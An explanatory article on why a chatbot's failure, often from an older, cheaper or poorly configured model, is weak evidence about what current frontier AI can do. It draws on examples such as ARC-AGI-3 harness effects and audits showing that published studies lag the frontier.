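# Inferring current AI capability from the failures of earlier and cheaper models

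## From one model's failure to a claim about current AI

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and writes by predicting one small piece of text at a time. Products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. Researchers test these systems in published studies, and ordinary users test them every day without meaning to. When a chatbot fails at a task, both groups often conclude that AI cannot do it. That conclusion may be true, but how far the failure supports it depends on which model failed, how the tester had set it up and how long ago it failed.

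### Versions, tiers and settings

Developers release new versions of their models quickly. OpenAI, for example, released three in eight weeks. GPT-6 Sol came out on 22 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). GPT-6.1 Sol followed a week later and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, according to *OpenAI API models*, an independent list of releases from endoflife.date.

Each developer also sells several models at once, ranging from small and cheap to strong and expensive, and a model's place in that range is its tier. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists four current tiers. The strongest model, Claude Fable 5.2, costs $8 per million tokens of input (a token is a short chunk of text, often part of a word), and the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, costs from 10 cents. The tiers differ in what Anthropic's *Claude models explained* calls "how hard a problem they can reliably carry",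 rather than in the subjects they specialise in. Price is a poor guide to strength across generations. Anthropic still lists the much older Claude Opus 4 at $15, nearly twice the price of Fable 5.2.

The frontier model is the most capable model the public can use at a given date. Someone who opens ChatGPT without paying does not get it. OpenAI gives free accounts Luna, the cheapest model in its range. Sol and the still stronger Astra require a paid plan, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Free users can press "Think" for harder questions, but this makes Luna think for longer and does not switch to a stronger model. On OpenAI's own test of web search, the paid chat model leads the free one by about a dozen points, as Clubic's *GPT‑6 pour tous* reported in October 2026. Many people miss this difference because they assume that "ChatGPT is ChatGPT", as The Decoder's *OpenAI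 improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* puts it. OpenAI objected to that article that Luna was better than the model free users had before, which is true, but the free product still trails the paid one.

A product name can also stay the same while the model behind it changes. Developers who need stability can request a snapshot, which is one fixed build of a model.

The same snapshot can answer the same question differently on two tries. At every step, the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. Software around the model turns these scores into probabilities and usually draws the next token at random according to them. With scores z and a setting T called the temperature, the probability of token i is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j. If there are only two tokens, with scores 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token has a 73% chance at a temperature of 1 and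 an 88% chance at 0.5. One unlucky draw early in an answer can make the rest of it wrong. A single try is therefore less informative than the success rate, which is the share of repeated tries at the same question that a model gets right.

Two other settings, reasoning mode and tools, strongly affect how well a model performs. In a reasoning mode, the model writes out intermediate work before it answers. The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) explain in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that this helps because the type of network behind most language models cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass, and each extra token gives it more computation. Tools let a model search the web or run a program, for example. A test's configuration consists of the reasoning mode, tools, prompt, sampling settings and surrounding software. Elicitation is the effort a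 tester makes to get the model's best performance.

### The inference and its four gaps

Suppose a woman pastes her wedding guest list into a free chatbot in March and asks how many guests want the vegetarian meal. The chatbot answers 17. The right number is 19. She posts a screenshot, and in December somebody cites it as proof that AI cannot count. Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. This model got this question wrong, in this configuration, on this date.
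2. So this model cannot do the task.
3. So current AI cannot do the task.

Line 2 follows from line 1 only if the question is representative of the task and the configuration let the model perform as well as it could. Line 3 follows from line 2 only if the strongest tier shares the cheap tier's weakness and nothing relevant has changed since March.

Getting one question wrong doesn't show that a model can't do the task. The woman asked about one list, once, and perhaps the chatbot left out two guests who had written "vegetarian, but fish is fine". *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, a 2026 paper on diagnosing weak spots in models, gives other causes for a single wrong item besides a lack of ability, including an unstable generation and a fault in the software that extracts the answer. It treats such a failure as an observation, not yet a diagnosis. A question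 can also test something other than what it seems to. Language models became notorious for miscounting the letters in "strawberry", but a model may receive that word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether such models have minds, therefore compares the error to a limit of perception and draws no strong conclusion from it about the model's thinking.

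A model's result in one configuration may also fall short of the best it can do. The woman used the default setting, and the same free model might have counted correctly if it had thought for longer or run a few lines of code over the list. Millière and Rathkopf describe a clear example from Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation a variable number of times before answering. The model had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few rounds of computation it favoured "jars", but after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks", which is right. A tester who stopped early would have recorded a failure of common sense that the same model avoided with a little more computation.

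Prompts can matter as much. Millière and Rathkopf describe another case, in which people did better than language models at matching subjects to verbs in deeply nested sentences. Only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better.

The step from a cheap tier to the strongest one is the easiest to overlook, because a screenshot shows the name "ChatGPT" either way. Anthropic advises business customers to start with its most intelligent generally available model, partly because a smaller one makes it harder to tell a failure of the model from a failure of the setup. Someone reading another person's failure report has the same difficulty and usually less information. A stronger tier is more likely to succeed, but a lead of a dozen points on a test does not guarantee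 that the paid model will get any particular guest list right.

The last factor is the time between March and December. People keep sharing the screenshot after the model in it is no longer available, and the longer they share it, the more releases separate that model from the systems new readers could use.

This kind of overgeneralization also happens in formal research. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited published evaluations of language models. They found that the evaluations typically test models well behind the frontier, and they divided that gap into time, tier and configuration. They describe a made-up but typical case in which a clinical study tests GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with no reasoning mode, tools or web search. The study's abstract says that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a news headline then says that AI fails at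 it. Both make a class-level claim, a conclusion about language models or AI in general that rests on tests of particular models. Nobody in the example has lied, but a doctor who reads only the headline can't tell which model the study tested or how it was configured.

If each of the four assumptions independently has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is only 41%. The conclusion could still be true even if one of them fails. Gringras and Salahshoor write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth", and they leave open whether a frontier model with reasoning and tools would also fail in their clinical example. Similarly, the screenshot doesn't rule out that December's best model would also answer 17, but it gives little reason to think so.

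### Capability, performance and reliability

Much of the confusion comes from the word "can", which covers three different things. Performance is what a system did on a particular occasion, such as when the chatbot answered 17. Capability is what a system can do under good conditions. Reliability is how often it does so under a user's real conditions.

The first two come from the study of human minds, where researchers have long separated competence from performance. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test of whether she understands other people's beliefs because the wording confused her. Performance can also exceed competence, as when a student who doesn't know the material does well by cheating.

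Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a language model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", a term they define without assuming that models have intentions. They also distinguish a general ability from success on one occasion. For example, a baseball player who is able to hit home runs can still miss the next pitch.

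Their definition builds some reliability into capability, which seems right, since nobody would say a system can do arithmetic because it got one sum in a thousand right. But reliability also needs to be measured separately. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) several times on each task. One of their measures, outcome consistency, is (2p − 1)² for a task with success rate p, averaged over all tasks. An agent that succeeds on a task half the time scores 0, the worst value. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because its user knows what to expect. Two agents with the same average accuracy can therefore have very different consistency scores if one fails on the same tasks every time and the other fails on different tasks from run to run.

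The wrong count of vegetarians is a fact about performance. It is weak evidence about reliability, since it shows only that the success rate on that question, in that configuration, is below 100%. It is even weaker evidence about capability, because the answer came from a single attempt under conditions that nobody had tried to improve.

### Why one success proves more than one failure

One hypothesis about the chatbot is that it can never count the guest list correctly. Another is that it counts correctly 80% of the time. A failure is certain under the first hypothesis and has a 20% chance under the second, so one failure favours the first by five to one. A reader who began with no preference should now lean towards "never". A single correct count, however, would rule out "never" entirely.

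Repeating the test quickly strengthens the case for "never", but only against hypotheses that predict success in the same configuration. A third hypothesis is that the model fails without code and succeeds with it. Like "never", it predicts failure on every try without code, so even a thousand such failures cannot distinguish the two. Distinguishing them requires changing the configuration. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a statistical paper on tests that try to provoke harmful outputs, argues similarly that one output testers can reproduce is evidence about whether a model is capable of it under any elicitation at all, a question that no number of clean results can address.

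An earlier or cheaper model's successes are also better evidence about current AI than its failures. If a cheap model did a task properly last spring, the strongest model this winter very probably can too, although new versions occasionally lose an old skill. We can't similarly infer from the cheap model's failure that the strongest one would fail.

All this holds only if the success is genuine. A model can guess the right answer to a yes-or-no question, repeat an answer from its training data, or exploit a pattern unrelated to the task. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) describes models that judged whether one sentence follows from another by counting the words they share. Their accuracy fell to chance when testers removed that clue. The same paper warns against relying on single examples, which applies to screenshots of successes as well as failures.

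### When the failure itself is what matters

The wedding caterer needs to know whether the chatbot on her client's phone gives the right number, and its mistake is direct evidence about that, whatever Astra could do with a code tool. If the chatbot is right on 98% of lists, a firm that puts 200 lists through it should expect four wrong orders, regardless of any successes elsewhere. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), a study of models that operate a computer's screen and keyboard, likewise concludes that solving a task once does not show that a system will solve it again, so testers must repeat the run.

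A user also can't assume that a more capable model fixes the problem. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that, over 24 months of releases, reliability had improved much less than accuracy. So someone deciding whether to depend on a product should collect its failures in the tier and configuration they use, and give them full weight. But it would be a mistake to report those failures as a limit on what AI can do.

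### What a mistaken inference costs

Policy, forecasting and safety planning all depend on a view of what AI can do now. A health ministry that reads "AI fails at diagnosis" may fail to regulate a use that is already practical. A forecaster who assumes a free chatbot's errors show the current level of AI will predict every later milestone from the wrong starting point. The language-model researcher Samuel Bowman named this kind of error underclaiming. The opposite error is just as easy to make. An official who has learned to dismiss every reported failure as outdated may approve a system that still has the old weakness. Researchers have tended to guard only against overestimating AI. Millière and Rathkopf observe that people who study language models almost always use the distinction between performance and competence to discount successes and hardly ever to discount failures.

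Safety planners have a particular reason to care about capability, because someone who wants to misuse a model can keep trying. Suppose a model succeeds at some harmful task in 5% of independent tries. A tester who tries once will most likely see a failure, but an attacker who tries 50 times and can recognise a working result has a 92% chance of getting at least one.

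## Establishing which model, tier and configuration failed

To judge what a reported failure implies for current AI, a reader needs to know which system failed. Seven details identify the system: the product, date, snapshot, tier, reasoning mode, tools and prompt. Few reports contain all seven, but most contain enough to narrow the possibilities, which is often all the reader needs.

### Recovering the details

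It helps to find the original report, normally a post or a study, because news stories about a chatbot's blunder tend to leave out the model's name. A screenshot that has passed through several accounts has often lost its date and the beginning of the conversation, but the person who ran the test may still have both.

| Detail | Where to look | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The app's name and layout | Treat the system as unknown |
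| Date | The original post; a paper's methods section | Use the publication date as the latest possible date |
| Snapshot | The model menu in an app; the identifier in a paper | List the models the product offered on that date |
| Tier | A word such as "mini" or "opus" in the identifier; signs of a paid plan | Consider the cheapest and the strongest tier |
| Reasoning mode | A line showing how long the model thought | Consider it both on and off |
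| Tools | Web links or program code in the answer | Consider the task with and without them |
| Prompt | The whole conversation, with any files | Treat the question as approximate |

The date deserves the most effort, because it limits which models could have given the answer. For a paper, this means the date of the test, which can be long before publication. When a paper doesn't give the test date, Gringras and Salahshoor assume that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. This rule is rough, since the typical delays they use for particular fields range from 97 days in scientific reasoning to 231 in education.

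An exact identifier in a paper, such as "claude-opus-4-7", gives the model's family, tier and version. A family name such as "GPT-4" can cover several releases.

Asking a chatbot which model it is is not a reliable way to identify it. The chatbot generates its answer from its training and any instructions from the operator, and these may not include the right name.

The prompt also includes the messages before the last question. The woman who asked about her wedding guests may have told the chatbot ten messages earlier to leave out the children, in which case an answer of 17 might have been correct.

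ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of reasoning tests, lists the model name, reasoning levels and token limits for each model it tests. For its public tests, it also publishes the model's outputs, the costs and the score on each task. Ordinary failure reports give far less detail, and many published papers also leave out basic settings.

### Working with bounds

When a label fits several models, a reader can work out what to conclude if it refers to the weakest of them, and again if it refers to the strongest. If the conclusion is the same, the missing detail doesn't matter.

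If the guest-list screenshot shows only that the product was ChatGPT and the month was March, the answer could have come from anything between the free model with no extra thinking and the best paid model of that month with reasoning switched on. Either way, the model is about eight months older than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the screenshot does not test December's frontier model. It also can't settle whether the best AI available in March could count a guest list, because it is direct evidence if the answer came from the best paid model with reasoning on, but hardly evidence at all if it came from the free one.

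Gringras and Salahshoor had this problem on a large scale, because the main model in 1,897 of the papers they analysed was identified only as "ChatGPT". They measured each paper's distance from the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI produces by combining many benchmark scores into one number per model. By default they took "ChatGPT" to mean GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023, an early and weak candidate, and the median gap across all the papers was 10.45 points. When they instead assumed the strongest OpenAI model available in ChatGPT on any plan at the time, the median gap fell to 2.21. The median paper trailed the frontier under both assumptions, but the size of the gap depended heavily on which model they took "ChatGPT" to mean.

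The full text of 189 of these papers named an OpenAI model, which allowed a partial check on what they meant by "ChatGPT". The named model was stronger than the oldest candidate, which was the default, in 119 papers, the same in 70 and weaker in none. But guessing from the date would often have meant assuming too new a model. Of 75 tests run after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, 46 used something older.

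Neither end of the range is therefore a safe guess. A reader who has to pick one should pick the end that makes their own conclusion harder to reach. That is the strongest possible model for someone who wants to dismiss the failure as outdated, and the weakest for someone who wants to use it as evidence against today's AI.

### Product names that hide the model

The most common source of confusion is ChatGPT's free plan, which leaves out OpenAI's stronger models. The analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison (2026) quoted in February, put the share of ChatGPT users who don't pay at 90% or more.

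Even if 90% of ChatGPT users have free accounts, their share of screenshots may be smaller, because paying customers presumably use the product more. If each paying customer posted ten times as many screenshots as a free user, slightly more than half of all screenshots would come from paid accounts. An unlabelled screenshot could easily come from either kind of account, which is why the bounds are useful.

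A chatbot's voice mode may run on a different model from its text version. In April 2026 the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode used a much older and weaker model. When asked, it gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training text ends, and Willison (2026) concluded that it was a model of the GPT-4o era. A model can misreport its own cutoff, so questions about later events would be a useful check. If he was right, anyone who tested "ChatGPT" by talking to it that spring was testing technology about two years old. People expect the opposite, because a machine that talks seems more advanced than one that types.

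The AI summaries above search results are harder to trace to a model, since they often appear without a model name. The search company has to produce them quickly and in enormous numbers, which gives it a good reason to use a small, cheap model. A wrong summary is evidence about the search product, but a reader can rarely infer more from it.

Some products use a router to choose a model for each request. The router estimates how hard the question is and sends it either to a fast model or to a stronger, slower one. If a hard question looks easy, the router may send it to the fast model. Two people using the same product on the same afternoon can therefore honestly report opposite results.

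Safeguards can cause a similar switch. When a request looks dangerous, a provider may pass it to a weaker model instead of refusing it, so a harmless question about a virus may get a poorer answer than the named model would have given. Fallback models can also affect benchmarks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional assignments, a fallback model handled nine of the 122 tasks given to Claude Fable 5.2, and the leaderboard excluded those nine, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Excluding them could have noticeably affected the comparison, because they were about 7% of the test and Astra led Fable by only 5.5 percentage points.

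### Karpathy's two points

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who was on OpenAI's founding team, argued in April 2026 that people were talking past each other about AI because they had used different systems. One group had tried free ChatGPT or its voice mode and formed a view from its silly mistakes, such as its answer to the viral car wash question. The other group used the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6, for professional programming, mathematics and research, as The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports. Both groups described what they had seen accurately, since the free voice mode did fumble easy questions and the best paid coding product could reorganise a whole codebase in an hour.

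People often quote Karpathy's point about recency and tier, but his second point, which limits the first, gets less attention. He held that progress had been most dramatic in technical fields, for two reasons. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and a program rewards success. This works well for code, because a program can check whether the code passes its tests, but much less well for essays or advice. Technical work is also where business customers spend the most, so AI companies put most of their people on it.

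If he is right, a reader shouldn't discount every free-tier failure by the same amount. A free chatbot's failure to fix a bug is very weak evidence about what frontier models can do, but if it writes a dull wedding speech, a frontier model may well write a dull one too.

Karpathy was describing his impression of people's posts and gave no measurements. Reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra in November fit the pattern, though they are also only testimony. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi collected praise from people who used it for hard mathematics. The staff of Every, a 30-person company that tests new models on its own work, called the same model a real step back for writing.

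However, GPT-6.2 Sol beat the older GPT-6 Astra on LifeVal, OpenAI's own test of challenging everyday tasks, at about a seventh of the cost, according to IBTimes UK. So everyday performance was improving as well, and a newer lower-tier model had overtaken an older top-tier one. A reader who knows the models' tiers but not their dates could easily rank them wrongly.

The gap between tiers also varies by task. OpenAI reports that Sol came within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark. On the standard version of the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, the two were about 15 points apart.

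### How much a score can fall: SWE-bench Verified

Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how several downgrades could combine to lower scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models must fix real faults in open-source software. They start from Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting, which solved 80.8% of the tasks on the first attempt, averaged over 25 trials. They then apply nine downgrades, multiplying the score by the fraction that would remain after each one. Together, the fractions multiply to about 0.12, which leaves a score of 9.9%.

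They give the fractions for the first four steps. The running scores below follow from multiplying them out.

| Downgrade | Change of model in the same step | Fraction kept | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 4 | 0.90 | 72.7% |
| Tier | Claude Opus 4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.88 | 64.0% |
| Surrounding software | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.53 | 33.9% |
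| Tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o | 0.69 | 23.4% |
| Five further downgrades | (estimates only) | 0.42 together | 9.9% |

The table is less exact than it looks, because only its first three steps rest on direct measurements from this benchmark. Each of those steps changes the model as well as the setting. The third nearly halves the score, but it replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and also changes the software around the model, so nobody can tell from these numbers how much of the loss is due to the software. The fourth step compares models from two different companies. Gringras and Salahshoor interpolated that step and the remaining five from the nearest published results, so the 9.9% for the final configuration is an estimate.

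The multiplication also assumes that each downgrade removes the same fraction whatever else has changed. That is doubtful, because a model often needs the surrounding software to use its tools. Removing both may therefore reduce performance less than the two fractions suggest. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that one setting can make up for another.

The illustration is useful for showing how modest losses can compound into a large one. If nine factors each preserved 90% of performance and were independent, only 39% would remain. At 95% each, 63% would remain. A tester who makes nine small compromises that each seem reasonable could therefore measure far less than the model can do. But the illustration doesn't justify multiplying a free chatbot's score by eight to estimate what frontier models can do.

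### The same model in two setups: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 provides cleaner evidence because its makers ran the same model in two different setups. It is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal and the rules by exploring. Untrained people can solve all of the games. The score compares how many actions the model needs with how many people need, so a score of 70% doesn't mean that the model won 70% of the games.

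The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every frontier model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test launched in March 2026. A reader at the time could reasonably have taken this as a basic weakness in learning from experience. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 7.8%, and OpenAI investigated why a model that had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at simple games.

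The harness, the software that connects the model to the game, was part of the answer. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some short notes. Once the history grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of discarding it. On the public games, the same model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

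OpenAI gains from a higher score, but ARC Prize then ran its own comparison. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives GPT-6 Astra's best score as 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on one that uses OpenAI's features for managing long conversations. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% and 100% respectively, according to ARC Prize figures that thezvi quotes.

These runs also show that the effect of reasoning effort depends on the harness. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. On the adapted harness, it scored 98.0% and 98.6%, though there was little room left to improve. A tester who had measured the effect on one harness would have badly misjudged it on the other. More effort didn't always help, since the model scored 35.2% on the standard harness with reasoning switched off, twice its score at low effort.

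The setup explains only part of the 99.9% score, though The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the score to it. The setup accounts for the increase from 62.7% to 99.9%. But GPT-5.6 Sol had similar help in July and reached only 38.3% on the public games, and the standard score rose from under 1% in March to 70.3% in November. Most of that rise must have come from better models. Comparing 99.9% with the earlier 7.8% means comparing different models as well as different setups.

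The 100% is the November score that should count as evidence on whether AI can learn unfamiliar games of this kind. The strongest objection is that a programmer can build the solution into the harness. Researchers at Duke University did something like this with Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 97.1% on a game that its hand-made harness was designed for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can switch on, as long as testers report them along with the cost. That is a sensible rule, and OpenAI's settings meet it because they contain nothing about the games and the company's ordinary products use them.

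The 70.3% is the better number for comparing different companies' models fairly, because the standard harness gives them all the same plain interface. It also measures whether a model can decide for itself what to write down and remember. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions, and GPT-6.2 Astra still falls short of a full score. A developer who builds a product on a similarly plain interface should expect results closer to the lower number.

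### When most people use the cheap product

Some people object that it is beside the point to identify which model, tier and configuration failed. If nine in ten users never pay, they argue, then the free product is the AI most people use, and its failures are the ones that matter.

The objection is right for claims about deployed products, as it was for the wedding caterer. But "the free version of ChatGPT gets this wrong" is a different claim from "AI can't do this." If Astra does the task correctly, the second claim is false, but the first may still be true. The number of people who use each product doesn't affect whether AI can do the task.

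It also doesn't settle which claim matters more. A small group with the best model can have a large effect on everyone else. The paid coding product in Karpathy's comparison could find and exploit security holes in computer systems, which gave the owners of those systems good reason to care even if they had only used the free chatbot.

The product most people use also changes. Evans thought OpenAI moved into advertising partly to pay for giving free users its most powerful models. OpenAI's Noam Brown, whom thezvi quotes, advertised GPT-6.2 Astra as available for $20 a month. A claim about what ordinary users get therefore needs a date and a plan, as does a claim about the frontier.

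## How far published studies trail the frontier

A published study, like a screenshot, may show a model that is old, cheap or poorly set up. In 2026, three audits tried to measure how common this is. They used different methods and all found a considerable lag, although its size depends heavily on how the auditors filled in details that the papers had left out.

### How *Frontier Lag* measures the gap

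The largest audit is *Frontier Lag*, which Gringras and Salahshoor posted in May 2026 and revised in September. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of research, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT". Of the 112,303 matches, they kept the 18,574 that tested at least one named language model on a practical task and gave a numerical result. They compared papers in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and grouped the rest together.

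The two authors couldn't read that many papers, so they had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, extract the details from each title and abstract. It also read the full text of the 4,766 papers they could obtain in machine-readable form. To check its work, both authors independently coded a sample of 450 papers. They agreed on which model a paper mainly tested in only 72% of the papers that both thought belonged in the audit, which was below the standard they had set in advance. Their protocol required them to stop then and revalidate the procedure, but they only revised it later.

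For each paper, they took the ECI score of the strongest model it tested and subtracted it from the score of the frontier model on the test date. They distinguish three parts of the problem:

- Time lag is the distance that builds up because stronger models came out before the test.
- Tier lag is the distance to a stronger model that the same developer released at about the same time. A paper that tested GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was available has a tier lag.
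- Missing configuration means that the paper doesn't say whether reasoning or tools were on, for example. It has no value in ECI points, so the audit can only count how often papers leave such details out.

### The size of the gap

Across the 12,668 papers for which a gap could be calculated, the median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The middle half of the gaps ranged from 1.12 to 16.72 points, and 17% of the papers tested the frontier model. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 10.45 points is about nine months of progress.

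The audit's formal test of whether the gap exceeds zero adds little. A tested model can hardly be ahead of the frontier, so in a sample this large almost any lag would pass the test. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge this and rely on the size of the gap instead.

The size of the gap is less certain. In the 746 papers that state when they tested the model and whose model has an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months of progress. This figure doesn't depend on guessed dates, but it comes from a small and possibly unusual group of papers. The gap may be smaller in this group because researchers who record the date also take more care to test a current model, or because the guessed dates exaggerate the gap in the other papers.

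The gap also varied by field, from a median of 3.09 points in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education. The gap grew by an average of 4.07 points a year. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the models in published studies improved only about two-thirds as fast.

The gap grew very unevenly, with a median of 12.63 points for papers published in 2023, 2.21 in 2024 and 14.01 from 2025 onwards. The dip is probably due to how long GPT-4, the most common main model in 2024, stayed close to the frontier. The 4.07 figure therefore can't be projected forward as a constant rate.

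By early 2026 the most common main model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024, followed by the older GPT-4. Of the 3,868 papers from 2026, 185 seem to have used GPT-3.5 or something older as their main model, but only 33 of those named such a model. Most of the others wrote "ChatGPT", the ambiguous name discussed in the previous section. When Gringras and Salahshoor dropped every paper that mentioned ChatGPT without a version, the overall median gap fell to 7.49 points. The ambiguous name therefore accounts for part of the gap, but papers that identify their models also trail the frontier.

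### Why the tier-lag test can't fail

The median tier lag was 12.63 points across 4,014 papers, but the audit calculated a tier lag only for papers where the tested model had a stronger sibling. The sibling had to come from the same model family, have a higher ECI score, be available by the test date and have a release date within 90 days of the tested model's. Every paper that meets these conditions has a positive tier lag by definition, so the median would be positive even if only a handful of researchers had ever chosen a cheaper model. A positive median is therefore not strong evidence that researchers test cheap models when better ones are available.

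The median of 12.63 points can still describe how large the lag was among the papers that had one, but it is also fragile. Nearly two-thirds of the comparisons involve the same pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023 and GPT-4 from March 2023. The audit dates them exactly 90 days apart. With OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4, the gap is 91 days, which would disqualify the pair. Correcting that date lowers the median to 8.54. On another capability scale, the Artificial Analysis index, the median tier lag was zero.

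### What the assumed test date does

For most papers, the gap is calculated from a test date estimated with the 180-day rule in the previous section. Because the frontier keeps moving, an error in that date can change the gap. Suppose a paper published on 1 December 2025 tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 142. The rule dates the test to 4 June, when the best model, o3, scored about 147, so the gap is about 5 points. If the test actually took place in September, after the release of GPT-5, which scores 150, the gap was at least 8 points.

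Gringras and Salahshoor repeated the calculation with other delays:

| Assumed delay between test and publication | Median gap (ECI points) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

The gap is positive and growing in every row, but the top figure is almost four times the bottom one. The 180-day delay is probably too short for journal articles. It approximates the typical time from submission to publication, but researchers also need time to write the paper after running their tests. A longer delay would bring the median closer to the 3.52 points found in the papers that give a date. For preprints, which are posted without waiting for peer review, 180 days may well be too long, which would make them look closer to the frontier than they were.

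The top row roughly shows how far the median paper's model trailed the frontier on the day the paper came out, including the distance added by the delay before publication. If the frontier continues to rise by 14 points a year, that model will be almost 29 points behind a year later. A reader who finds the paper in a search at that point may easily take it for recent evidence.

### What papers leave out

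Only 18.4% of the full texts give a test date (28% in medicine and 5% in coding). Of the 524 papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% report whether it was on. The figure for abstracts, which are all that many readers read, was 2.2%.

About 72% of papers explain how they prompted the model, but only 5.6% of papers on models that can use tools state whether the model had access to them. Just 36 of 3,052 papers, or 1.2%, report every setting that applied to their model. This share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in 2026.

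These figures cover only what papers report, and a paper that doesn't mention reasoning may still have used it. The full texts aren't a random sample, because medicine and education make up a larger share of them than of the other papers. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit of 159 medical papers in leading journals, which found that about half gave the date. Better journals may therefore give the date more often.

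They also counted the papers with three problems: a gap of at least 12 points, a minimal or poorly described setup, and a general conclusion about AI without a human comparison. In the fields where they expected such a comparison, 8.9% of papers had all three. The share rises to 36.8% if the third problem requires only a general conclusion or a missing comparison, rather than both.

### Do critics pick weaker models?

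Gringras and Salahshoor found no support for the prediction that papers with negative conclusions about AI trail the frontier by more than papers with positive ones. They had registered this prediction before they did the analysis. It would follow if critics of AI found failures by testing weak models, as people who are impressed by AI often suspect.

After adjustment for field, year and journal, the models in negative papers were an estimated 0.29 points closer to the frontier than those in positive papers (95% confidence interval: 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away). Even if they were 0.20 points further away, as the suspicion about negative papers would predict, that gap would equal only about five days of frontier progress.

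The result varied between subgroups. Negative papers were 0.90 points further behind the frontier in journals but 1.72 points closer to it among preprints. They were also further behind in 2024 and closer from 2025 onwards. The auditors fitted the comparison 14 times without correcting for this, so a few of these differences could have arisen by chance. All of them are small compared with the overall gap.

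Optimistic papers trail the frontier as much as negative ones, so a reader has no good reason to assume that a negative paper used an older or weaker model. But the lag weakens negative conclusions more, because newer models can usually do what an older model did and often succeed where it failed. This is a reason to check negative papers more carefully before applying them to current AI, whatever their authors' motives.

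The audit found no sign that critics choose weak models more than enthusiasts do, though some critics may well do so. This null result has limits. The comparison uses only the model's ECI score, so it would miss critics who tested a strong model with a poor prompt or with reasoning switched off. The language model's labels for positive and negative conclusions also agreed with the human labels slightly less than the auditors had required. The auditors had planned to adjust for authors' affiliations, as a rough guide to which models the authors could access, but didn't have the data.

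### Medical studies and the age of their models

For *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) collected 11,628 records dated January 2023 to June 2026 from PubMed, the main index of medical research. When a title or abstract named a model they could date, they measured the time from the release of the newest model family named to the study's publication. The average lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the spring of 2026.

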